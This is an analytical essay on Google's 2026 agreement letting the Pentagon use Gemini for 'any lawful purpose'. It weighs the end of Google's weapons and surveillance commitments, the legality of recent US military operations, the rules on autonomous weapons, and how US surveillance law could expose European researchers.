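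Hassabis is right that the 2018 text weighed benefits against harms, both among the objectives and in the clause on overall harm. But that clause was only one of four items on the list. The other three, on weapons, surveillance and international law, made no exception for large benefits, which is what made them worth having. Google deleted the clauses on weapons and surveillance without replacing them. The claim that nothing has changed is wrong on any ordinary reading of the two documents.

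Turner slightly overstates the case. A company would violate even a rule that only requires weighing benefits against harms if it went ahead with something it believed would do more harm than good. But outsiders can't see what Google's managers believed, so they could hardly ever show such a violation, and Turner's argument mostly holds. The agreement makes a violation even harder to show because Google approved uses it did not yet know about. Google can still estimate the effects of military AI in general, but much more crudely than it could judge a particular project.

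Hassabis made both statements a year before the agreement, while defending the new principles, so they don't show what he thought of the contract Google signed in 2026.

### The drone swarm contest

In early 2026 Google did turn down a military project. It had entered a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology that would let commanders steer swarms of autonomous drones by voice, turning a spoken word such as "left" into digital instructions. Its submission was among the successful ones, but on 11 February Google told the government it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports, citing internal records, that the decision followed an ethics review.

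Google's official reason for leaving the Pentagon's drone swarm contest was a lack of "resourcing". UAS Vision's reprint, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, reports that a spokesperson later said Google wanted to concentrate on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. The records also show that several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. Google therefore probably withdrew for ethical reasons. Later stages of the contest were to cover "target-related awareness" and missions from "launch to termination", which comes close to what the 2018 weapons clause excluded.

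So Google still had some limit a year after the list was gone. But it had entered the contest first, which would have been harder under a written ban on weapons. Because the limit is unwritten, a different review board could decide differently next time without having to announce anything.

The Next Web suggests that Google draws its line between selling access to general-purpose models and building specific weapons. This matches Hassabis's distinction between commodity and bespoke technology, and it fits the agreement, which involves no special military model. (The Next Web is mistaken in having Google leave the contest on the day of the agreement. It had left more than ten weeks earlier, and only the news came out at the same time.)

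Anthropic applied for the same contest after deciding that its proposal complied with its own ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not select it. Anthropic was thus willing to build something for drones as long as the contract limited the use, while Google refused to build it and then supplied a general model with almost no binding limits on use. Google's approach keeps its engineers from working on weapons but does much less to keep its technology away from them, because the Pentagon's own programmers can connect Gemini to other military software.

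### DeepMind's own promises

Google had reportedly made a stricter promise to DeepMind when it bought the London laboratory in 2014, four years before the AI Principles. According to TIME, Hassabis insisted on a contract clause that prohibited military use of DeepMind's technology. The clause disappeared during several corporate restructurings. When Perrigo asked him about it, Hassabis did not dispute that it had existed.

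Neither side has published the clause, so it is impossible to say whether Google breached it or DeepMind's leaders agreed to waive it. Hassabis's defence of working with governments makes it more likely that they agreed. Google made the promise to DeepMind, not to the public or to its wider staff. The promise matters here mainly because DeepMind now builds Gemini, and a complete ban on military use would have ruled out the agreement.

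In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, asked companies and researchers to pledge publicly that they would "neither participate in nor support" the development, production, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without further human intervention. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and Hassabis signed in his own name. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, also signed, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018).

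The signatories made this pledge separately from Google's AI Principles, so Google's revision of the principles did not cancel it. The defence that Google changed its policy before acting therefore does not apply to the pledge. Hassabis told Axios in 2025 that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

Turner argues that Google DeepMind is already supporting such weapons, because it builds the best model it can for a military that wants them and has no binding assurance that the model won't be used in them. The Pentagon is serious about them, and has asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the 2027 budget, The Next Web reports. But there is no public evidence that Gemini is part of any autonomous weapon, and "support" usually means more than selling a general product that the buyer might misuse. If it didn't,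 almost every company that sells computers to the Pentagon would be supporting these weapons too.

The clause on safety filters could lead Google DeepMind to break its pledge. If the Pentagon asked Google to adjust a filter so that Gemini could choose targets for a weapon of this kind, and the laboratory's engineers helped, they would be taking part in the weapon's development. The agreement obliges Google to assist with lawful requests, and the public would probably not hear about such a request.

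## Does "any lawful purpose" keep military use within the law?

The phrase "any lawful purpose" keeps military use within the law only partly, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. In the eight months before Google signed the agreement, the US military attacked boats at sea, seized the president of Venezuela and went to war with Iran. UN officials and many international lawyers consider these operations illegal, while the Trump administration defended them all. American law leaves a president much freer to use force than international law does, so the government can treat an operation as lawful even if it violates the UN Charter. Congress could tighten the limit, but its main attempt seems to have still been a draft at the end of November 2026.

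### Mayrhofer's argument

Mayrhofer makes this charge briefly and links to assessments by lawyers and UN officials. Spelled out, his argument is that the government decides for itself whether an operation is lawful and has recently approved several unlawful ones. Google therefore learns very little from a promise of lawful use.

Mayrhofer's examples concern international law, but a contract between an American company and the American government most naturally refers to American law. The clauses that journalists have quoted do not specify which law applies. If "lawful" refers only to American law, the operations he lists may have met the contract's standard. That would hardly reassure him, since the contract would then permit what he objects to.

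### When a state may use force, and how it may fight

International law has separate rules for when a state may go to war and how it may fight. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against one another. A state may do so if the Security Council authorizes it, or in self-defence under Article 51 if it suffers an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack.

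International humanitarian law binds both sides once fighting starts, regardless of who was in the wrong for starting it. Armed forces may attack soldiers and military objects but not civilians. They must take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, and must call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be out of proportion to the military advantage.

Outside an armed conflict, human rights law applies and is much stricter. Police may kill a suspect only as a last resort to protect life. Whether the military may lawfully kill a smuggler in a speedboat therefore depends largely on whether the smuggler is an enemy fighter or a criminal suspect.

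### The boat strikes

In early September 2025, US forces began bombing boats they suspected of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and then also in the Pacific. By the end of October they had reportedly killed more than 60 people. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the strikes "violate international human rights law" and had to stop, according to UN Geneva's *US strikes in Caribbean and Pacific breach international law* (2025). In November, three independent experts who report to the UN wrote in *Unprovoked lethal strikes by the United States against vessels at sea* (Tidball-Binz, Saul and Katrougalos, 2025) that the attacks appeared to be unlawful killings and might amount to international crimes.

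The administration claims self-defence and treats the traffickers as enemies in an armed conflict. If it were right, US forces could kill them without first trying to arrest them. UN experts rejected this position in September 2026, in a statement republished as IDPC's *United States* (2026). They argued that Article 51 does not apply because cartels are not carrying out armed attacks on the United States, and that drug trafficking is a matter for law enforcement. By then at least 223 people had died. JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026) reports that the strikes had resumed in August after a break of several months.

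The experts have the better argument. Drugs kill many Americans, but selling a harmful product is very different from an armed attack. If selling drugs counted as an armed attack, states could bomb smugglers almost anywhere. Even under the administration's theory, the military would need to know that the people on a particular boat belonged to the enemy.

### The attack on Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 US forces bombed targets in Venezuela, captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to the United States. Dill (2026), a professor of global security at Oxford, argues in *The illegality of the US attack against Venezuela is beyond debate* that the operation met none of the UN Charter's exceptions to its ban on force. The United States did not seek a Security Council mandate, and it faced no actual or imminent armed attack from Venezuela. Removing a dictator or fighting the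 drug trade is not an exception, even if the motive is sincere. Dill says capturing a head of state was a further violation. The head of Chatham House's international law programme reached the same conclusion in *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026).

US officials called the strikes on Venezuela law enforcement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said this was why the administration had not needed to inform Congress beforehand, according to OSV News' *Venezuela strikes, takeover plans violate international law, says Notre Dame scholar*. Dill replies that no state may enforce its laws on another's territory without that state's consent, and that the bombing started an international armed conflict whatever officials called it. Trump also announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela for the time being, which goes well beyond an arrest.

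The description makes more sense as an argument about American law, under which a president needs less approval from Congress to make an arrest than to wage war. IFHV, an institute for the law of armed conflict in Bochum, Germany, interprets one official statement this way, as tailored to an American audience (IFHV 2026). Other officials dismissed law altogether. Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, spoke of a world "governed by strength".

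Dill finds this more dangerous than a bad legal argument. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States spent a long time seeking the Security Council's approval and went to great lengths to explain itself in legal terms. It barely tried to do so over Venezuela. Mayrhofer's argument therefore needs a small correction, because on Venezuela the administration ignored international law more than it misjudged it. That is worse for a supplier, because good lawyers can correct a misjudgement only if someone asks them.

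Several governments avoided calling the attack illegal. Britain did not say so explicitly, and Germany called the matter "complex". Dill suspects that they wanted to keep their influence in Washington. Her explanation is plausible, since none of the possible legal defences comes close to justifying the attack.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader and several top commanders. About a month later, more than 100 US-based international law experts, including former government legal advisers and former military lawyers, published an open letter in Just Security, *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026). They call the attack a clear violation of the UN Charter because Iran had not attacked either country, there was no evidence of an imminent threat, and the Security Council had not authorized the attack.

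On 10 March the administration sent the Security Council its justification in the kind of letter that Article 51 requires from a state claiming self-defence. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a Just Security article by someone who has helped draft such letters, finds this one unconvincing.

Two law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, are more sympathetic to the attack. They suggest that the strikes, and the mild reaction of some Western states, reflect a general dissatisfaction with the ban on force, and that the law must adapt. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a reply by other scholars, argues that the attack was a war of aggression. Shany and Cohen raise a serious question about what the law should become, but their call for change implies that existing law did not allow the attack.

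The experts are more cautious about how the United States fought. Their most serious example is a strike that hit a primary school in the town of Minab on the first day of the war. Iranian officials say at least 175 people died, many of them children. Trump blamed Iran, but a preliminary Pentagon investigation reportedly found that US forces had carried out the strike based on outdated intelligence, although commercial satellite images suggest the building had been a school for a decade. The experts think the strike probably violated humanitarian law and could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

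If the investigation is right, nobody meant to hit a school. The purpose was presumably to destroy a military target, which is lawful. The contract's rule about purposes doesn't prevent mistakes when someone pursues a lawful purpose with bad data, and a model that quickly summarizes old intelligence in confident language could make such mistakes more likely.

The experts also criticize Hegseth's announcement on 13 March that the military would show "no quarter", which means killing enemies who try to surrender. The Pentagon's manual forbids such a declaration. The experts also report that he has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and that the Pentagon has abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. If the government judges the legality of its own actions, its lawyers have to feel free to say no. The new lawyers may feel less free to do so because they know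 their predecessors were replaced, though this doesn't prove that they give worse advice.

None of these assessments is a court judgment, and professors and UN experts cannot bind the United States. But the legal case against the attacks on Venezuela and Iran is about as strong as such cases get, and the case against the boat strikes is also strong. Mayrhofer's claim that the US military has already broken international law is well founded, though it is better established for the decisions to use force than for particular strikes in Iran, whose legality depends heavily on what the attackers knew.

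### How American law can allow what international law forbids

The US Constitution makes treaties part of American law, but courts will enforce many of them only if Congress has passed a statute to carry them out. A newer statute also overrides an older treaty. In practice, nobody can get an American court to stop a war because it violates the UN Charter. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents of both parties have ordered attacks without a declaration, and judges usually leave that dispute to Congress and the White House.

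Practice Source's *Law school professors say strikes on Iran violate international law* reports both objections. Three Yale professors argued that Trump lacked the authority to start the war without Congress. One of them, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, also argued that Trump had violated the UN Charter. A vote in Congress would have met only the constitutional objection, so the war would have been lawful under US law but still unlawful under international law.

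American law gives more force to the rules on how to fight. Congress has made certain war crimes federal crimes, and soldiers can face a court-martial. An order to shoot prisoners would be unlawful in any sense of the word, so the contract would not allow the Pentagon to use Gemini to help carry it out.

Many of the individual tasks an army performs in an illegal war, however, are legal. Suppose a president starts a war in violation of the UN Charter, and an officer asks Gemini to find missile launchers in satellite images. A launcher is a legitimate military target, so humanitarian law allows a strike on it even though the war itself is illegal. A contract that requires only that each purpose be lawful could therefore cover nearly all the work of such a war. This is probably the strongest reason for pacifists, and anyone else who objects to offensive war, not to be reassured by the phrase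 "any lawful purpose."

### Did AI play a part?

All three operations began before Google signed the agreement on 27 April 2026, so they did not result from it. They show what kind of customer Google had, and they were public knowledge when it signed.

The US military has confirmed only in general terms that it used AI in the war with Iran. In the first weeks, the model used for classified work was more likely Claude than Gemini, because Google had not yet signed its classified agreement and Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models in late April.

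The distinction is harder to draw after April. In July the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee still described the Iran war as having "no end in sight" (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The boat strikes resumed in August. By then the Pentagon could have used Gemini in either campaign, but whether it did is unknown.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

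"Lawful" is an especially loose limit on autonomous weapons, because no treaty or American statute bans them as a category. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) describes the current version, which took effect in January 2023.

The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI rules, the military must test the weapons, and people must be able to step in if one starts behaving in unintended ways. Senior officials also review new weapons of this kind.

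These requirements are mostly procedural. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive also does not clearly define "appropriate levels". The phrase does not necessarily mean that a person must approve every shot. A commander who switches on an automatic defence system for an hour, knowing what it will fire at, might satisfy it.

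The agreement uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight and control", and doesn't define it either. If the Pentagon interprets that phrase according to its own directive, it can change the meaning of Google's reservation about weapons by rewriting the directive.

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks to American soldiers and allies if a new version cut testing short or gave commanders less room for judgement.

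An update could also make the rules stricter. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets now matters as much as the drone that fires, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include that software. This change would bring the most likely military uses of a model such as Gemini more clearly under the directive. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* points out that the order also asked the Pentagon to preserve the chain of command.

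The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. It can do so without Google's consent or a vote in Congress.

### Should suppliers set the limits at all?

Defenders of the lawful-use standard can accept much of this and still think Mayrhofer is wrong to look to companies for limits on military use. They argue that in a democracy, elected governments, Congress and the courts should decide how the military fights. If every supplier wrote its own rules, the military would have a different code of conduct for each product it bought. Companies could also impose bad limits as easily as good ones, for example by refusing to help defend an ally because they do business with its enemy.

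The standard also has a practical advantage. If Congress banned a certain use of AI, the ban would apply under Google's contract immediately, without renegotiation.

The argument is right about who should ultimately set the limits, but much less accurate about who is setting them now. The administration did not inform Congress before attacking Venezuela, and in the Yale professors' view it needed approval from Congress for the war with Iran and never got it. Judges tend to avoid such questions. In Anthropic's case, the appeals court in Washington even declined to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war whose legality no court had examined.

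The people most at risk from an illegal attack, such as a family in Minab, also have no say in American elections. International law exists partly to protect people in that position, so an appeal to democracy cannot fully replace it.

Limits set by suppliers are a poor substitute for legislation, but without legislation they may be one of the few restraints available. A company could agree to drop its restrictions once Congress had passed rules on the same subject.

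### What Congress has done

Congress sets military policy mainly through the annual National Defense Authorization Act. The act for 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, according to LawAI. Many of them push the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, while others require it to develop standards for assessing the models it uses. Lawfare reports that Section 1061 gives Congress more insight into autonomous weapons, including the Pentagon's legal analysis of them, but the section leaves the legal decision to the government.

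The draft for 2027 would go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June 2026, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out its main points:

- Human operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
- The military must keep records of the data and logic by which a system selects targets.
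- Systems must operate in compliance with international law as well as Pentagon policy.
- No AI may make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee would also set up a register of failures and near misses and write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it on its own. Republicans on the committee accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

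The committee's bill largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills, and it leaves out a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, would do much of the work of checking the systems.

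According to the Arms Control Association, the House version tells the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the Pentagon more discretion. The House Armed Services Committee also included a programme for reporting AI incidents.

Outside groups want stricter limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" that would guarantee a human operator at least a few seconds to think before an AI weapon acts, according to Axios. Five seconds is very little time to check a target, so the proposal shows how little current rules require. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to put robust limits in the bill.

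By then the bill was in trouble. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July in protest against the war with Iran. A week later the House passed its own version 216 to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed law on voter identification. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed text with the Senate committee's draft.

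On 30 September, without waiting for Congress, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Such a command needs a statute, and the Senate committee's draft contains a version of one. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November plans for what happens if Congress passes nothing, in which case the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo suggests that the bill had not become law by then, and that the Pentagon thinks it can do a good deal without it.

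If the Senate committee's language became law, American law would itself require AI weapons to comply with international law, and "lawful" in Google's contract would come closer to what Mayrhofer means by the word. The Pentagon would still judge its own compliance first, but investigators could check the targeting records afterwards. The new law would do little to stop a president from starting an illegal war.

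## Could the agreement expose European researchers to surveillance?

It could, but there is no public evidence that it has. American law gives people in Europe little protection against US intelligence agencies, and the agreement's caution about mass surveillance covers only people inside the United States. The Pentagon could therefore use Gemini to analyse Europeans' emails, travel and contacts if it had a foreign intelligence purpose. The Pentagon could do most of this without Google, and the known terms give it no access to Google users' data. Gemini would mainly speed up the analysis, letting analysts study far more people than they have time for now.

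### What Mayrhofer wrote

Mayrhofer writes that the US government has become hostile to educational institutions, and so to him as a European academic. He expects "any lawful purpose" to include mass surveillance of EU citizens. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) quotes his conclusion that, under the agreement, Google's AI products "will likely be used directly against me and mine".

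Mayrhofer wrote about himself and those close to him, and about EU citizens as a whole, though some press summaries turned this into a warning about European researchers in general. His conclusion follows only if the US government has a reason to monitor people like him, American law permits it, and the Pentagon uses Gemini to do it.

### Is the US government hostile to European academics?

As evidence of hostility, Mayrhofer links to a Politico article about Ghent University in Belgium, which warned its staff in 2025 about working with the United States. Belga News Agency's *UGent warns of possible academic risks in cooperating with US under Trump* reports that the university told travellers to expect stricter border controls and possible trouble if they criticised the US government. It also told them to consult the university before answering questions from US authorities about diversity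 or climate policy. New partnerships with American institutions would have to pass a human rights review. The Brussels Times' *Ghent University warns against collaborating with US under Trump* (2025) reports that Ghent also advised researchers to keep sensitive data only on its own servers, to prevent censorship or data loss. As both outlets describe it, the warning was about academic freedom and did not mention spying.

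Other European universities had similar experiences. *Not in line with American ideology?* (van Pelt, 2025) describes a 36-question survey that US agencies sent in spring 2025 to scientists they funded in the EU, Britain and Australia. The questions covered work on diversity and environmental justice, "problematic language" and ties with China. The US embassy asked Flemish universities to distance themselves from "anti-American" ideologies and to say whether they took sufficient counter-terrorism measures against their own staff, according to Belga News Agency's *US embassy asks Flemish universities about diversity policy*. Four projects at the University of Copenhagen lost American funding (University Post's *University of Copenhagen rector condemns Trump’s Harvard crackdown*). Delta's *Data gone, partnerships ended* reports that several Dutch scientists lost access to their research data.

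The case closest to Mayrhofer's fear is that of a French researcher whom US immigration officers reportedly refused entry after finding messages on his phone that criticised the Trump administration. This is only one side's account, repeated by the rector of the University of Copenhagen to University Post. The rector said such treatment was "not the norm", but suggested that staff consider taking a clean computer to the United States. In autumn 2025 Jan Danckaert, the head of the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, pulled out of a Belgian trade mission because, The Brussels Times reported, he no longer expected to get a visa after criticising the US government's treatment of universities.

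Friederike Schröder, who manages an association of 15 large German universities, described a milder change. She told QS Insights that it was "less a sudden rupture" than a "climate shift", with both sides more cautious but ties still deep.

Mayrhofer is right that the US government has put pressure on European universities, but much of it concerned money, diversity and climate research, and he works on computer security. It also came mostly from research funders, diplomats and border officers, while Google's agreement is with the Pentagon. If a border officer objects to a critical text message, that is weak evidence that military intelligence wants to read a professor's email.

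### What Section 702 allows

The US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that this protection generally does not cover foreigners whose property the government searches abroad. Statutes and presidential orders provide most of their protection.

The main statute is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Its original provisions require the government to show a special court probable cause to believe that a target is a foreign power or works for one. In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which removed this requirement for foreigners outside the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence instead write rules for choosing targets and handling their data. For up to a year after the court approves the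 rules, agencies can choose targets under them without a judge approving each one, and can order companies that carry or store communications to help.

The agencies can target anyone they reasonably believe is a foreigner abroad if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence, even if the person is not suspected of a crime or of working for a foreign state. The court currently allows collection on terrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and the international drug trade, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*. The "foreign governments" category is the most likely to affect academics. For example, a professor who advises a ministry on sanctions may well exchange emails that US agencies would want to read.

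Defenders of Section 702 emphasize how selective it is. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes one page fact sheet on FISA Section 702* (2026) describes the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. These are the easiest cases to defend, and the law allows a wider range of targets. But the number of targets partly supports the defenders' argument. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 worldwide in 2025. Even if all of them lived in the EU, which has about 450 million inhabitants, they would make up less than one in a thousand of its population.

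The agencies also collect what other people write to a target, which brings many more people into their databases. If, for illustration, each target exchanged messages with 100 different people, the databases would hold messages from about 35 million people. A researcher who answered one email from a foreign official could be among them.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 702 also allowed agencies to search the collected data when vetting foreigners who want to travel to the United States. This is a legal link between electronic surveillance and the travel problems Ghent warned about, although none of the reported cases is known to have involved such a search.

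### Presidential orders and data brokers

Section 702 applies to surveillance carried out with the help of companies in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) relies on Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, for much of what it intercepts elsewhere, such as signals from foreign cables and satellites. No court has to approve this surveillance. The NSA can also collect in bulk, which means taking in a stream of communications without first choosing whose messages it wants. Of the powers discussed here, this comes closest to "mass surveillance of EU citizens".

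Since 2022, Executive Order 14086 has restricted both kinds of surveillance. Joe Biden issued it to satisfy European courts, and Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes its limits as self-imposed by the president. Surveillance must be both necessary for a recognized intelligence priority and proportionate to it. An agency has to weigh the value of the information against the intrusion into people's privacy, whatever their nationality. It must prefer targeted collection, and may collect in bulk only for six purposes, including protection against terrorism, espionage and cyberattacks.

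The order also forbids surveillance meant to suppress criticism or dissent. Under this rule, it would be illegal for an NSA analyst to read Mayrhofer's email merely because he had called the Pentagon the "Ministry of War". The order therefore gives him more protection than Google's agreement does. But the agencies make the first judgement about proportionality themselves, in secret, and the president can change the order without asking Congress.

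American agencies face fewer obstacles when they buy data. Data brokers collect information such as phone locations, often from apps, and sell it. Executive Order 14086 deals with signals intelligence, so it probably does not cover these purchases. European privacy law restricts what companies may do with Europeans' data, but it is hard to enforce against brokers in the United States and does not bind the American agencies that buy from them. On 12 November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to end such purchases, though their campaign is mainly about Americans.

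The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, claims in its *FISA Sec. 702 myth vs. reality one pager* (2026) that the US government wants to use AI on data from brokers and data collected under Section 702. EPIC is also writing about Americans and does not mention Gemini. But if its claim is true, the government would face fewer legal obstacles to doing the same with data on Europeans.

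### Where the safeguards stand in December 2026

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues because the law lets existing court approvals run until they expire. The court reportedly approved another year of collection in March, which lasts until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. The matter was still unresolved in mid-November.

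The government has a serious argument for renewal, since it says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing comes partly from this programme. Wyden's side wants agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans. Neither renewal nor a warrant requirement would do much for a professor in Linz. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that agencies could still search for Europeans without a warrant.

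Europeans would benefit most if Congress did nothing, because after March the government would generally need a separate court order for each target whose messages it wanted from American companies. Surveillance under Executive Order 12333 would still continue. Two senior Republican senators have also asked the administration to identify other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap.

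Europe's main safeguard is the EU-US Data Privacy Framework of 2023, which lets companies send personal data to the United States on the basis that American law protects it adequately. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements because of US surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies. The current one includes a Data Protection Review Court, which examines complaints from Europeans who suspect unlawful surveillance. The court never tells complainants whether they were watched, even if, for example, a researcher wins a case.

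Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued in court that this body is not independent and that the rules on bulk collection are too weak. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The court assessed American protections as they stood in 2023, before Trump returned to office. Latombe appealed and was still waiting for a ruling in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

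A second challenge is in preparation. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed Trump to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the framework against companies. Max Schrems, the Austrian activist whose cases overturned both earlier arrangements, thinks the framework cannot survive the ruling. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, an article by his organisation noyb, also stresses that the review court sits inside the US Justice Department and that its independence depends on an executive order Trump could change at any time.

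The officials responsible for the framework disagree. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission told a conference that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side, not government access to data. She is right about the trade commission, which does not oversee intelligence agencies, but she does not address Schrems's argument about the review court, which is more relevant to surveillance. More than 3,700 organisations still relied on the framework in November, so noyb's claim that its structure "has just collapsed" was at least premature.

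The United States also has a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes. In January 2025 Trump dismissed several of its Democratic members, and Delta reported that European academies feared for the exchange of data with American researchers. *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging a court in November to protect the board. The board has continued to work, and in its latest report on Section 702 it called the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools, with robust protections for Americans' privacy. A board that the president can reshape at will is a weaker check, even if its findings are correct.

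All these safeguards still exist in some form, but several now depend on the restraint of a president Mayrhofer does not trust. His distrust seems reasonable, but it is not evidence that anyone has broken the rules.

### Does the agreement cover the NSA?

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so an agreement with the Pentagon could include it. But the clauses journalists have quoted do not mention the NSA, and the Pentagon's announcement of 1 May, as EconoTimes describes it, refers to classified networks in general. The NSA may have access to Gemini under this agreement, buy AI under a separate contract, or rely on other companies' models.

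Mayrhofer's worry also applies to the Pentagon's other intelligence organisations, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, which can receive information that the NSA has collected. Border officers and the FBI belong to other departments. If an airport officer searches a researcher's phone, this agreement gives the officer no right to use Gemini on it, although agencies may share what they know about a traveller.

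### Google's data and the government's data

None of the quoted terms allows Pentagon staff to look through Gmail accounts, though the phrase "used against" Europeans might suggest that. On a classified network, Gemini processes the data the government gives it, and installing it there does not give the government access to anyone's email.

Even before the agreement, the US government could use Section 702 to order Google to hand over a foreign target's communications, including Gmail messages. Google would have the same legal duty if it had refused to sign, so refusing would not have protected Gmail accounts from the NSA.

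Encryption helps more, because a company can hand over emails, photos and backups if it holds the keys, but it cannot decrypt data that only the user can unlock. The encrypted Android backups that Mayrhofer's team introduced give Europeans this protection. Google still has account details and connection records, which can reveal a lot about a person's contacts. Universities face the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2025, scholars urged them to reconsider their dependence on American technology companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Reconsider reliance on US tech companies, universities warned* (2025).

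The agreement could affect how the government uses data it has already collected. Intelligence agencies collect far more than their staff can read, so in practice the shortage of analysts protects most people whose messages they hold. A model that reads many languages and summarizes thousands of documents reduces that protection, even if the agencies collect no more data.

### An invented example

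Suppose a hydrologist at a Dutch university studies rivers that several Middle Eastern countries share. The hydrologist regularly emails an official in Iraq's water ministry whom the NSA targets under Section 702, so the agency already has their emails. A Pentagon intelligence office also has phone locations from a data broker and a collection of published scientific papers. An analyst there asks Gemini for a profile of the hydrologist.

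Gemini translates the Dutch and Arabic emails, matches three spellings of a name to one person and lists the hydrologist's co-authors, one of whom works in Tehran. The phone locations place the hydrologist at a hotel in Amman in the same week as the Iraqi official. They were there for a groundwater conference, but Gemini combines the emails, co-authors and phone locations into a two-page profile of a European scientist with regular access to a foreign government, an unexplained meeting in Jordan and an Iranian collaborator.

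Every fact in the profile is true, but together they mislead. An experienced analyst might notice this after checking the conference programme, but that becomes less likely if the office asks for profiles of a thousand researchers at once. At three working days each, one person would need more than 13 years to write them by hand. If Gemini writes them and the analyst spends 15 minutes checking each, the work takes about six weeks. If Gemini confuses two people with the same name in one profile out of fifty, twenty profiles would be wrong, and none of the researchers would know.

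All the data in the example could be legally obtained. The emails come from surveillance of a legitimate target, the locations from a purchase and the papers from public journals. Executive Order 14086 would still require a valid intelligence purpose for using the emails. The official's position might provide that purpose in the hydrologist's case, but profiling a thousand scientists would be much harder to justify as proportionate. The agreement would not call for any further caution, because these people are outside the United States.

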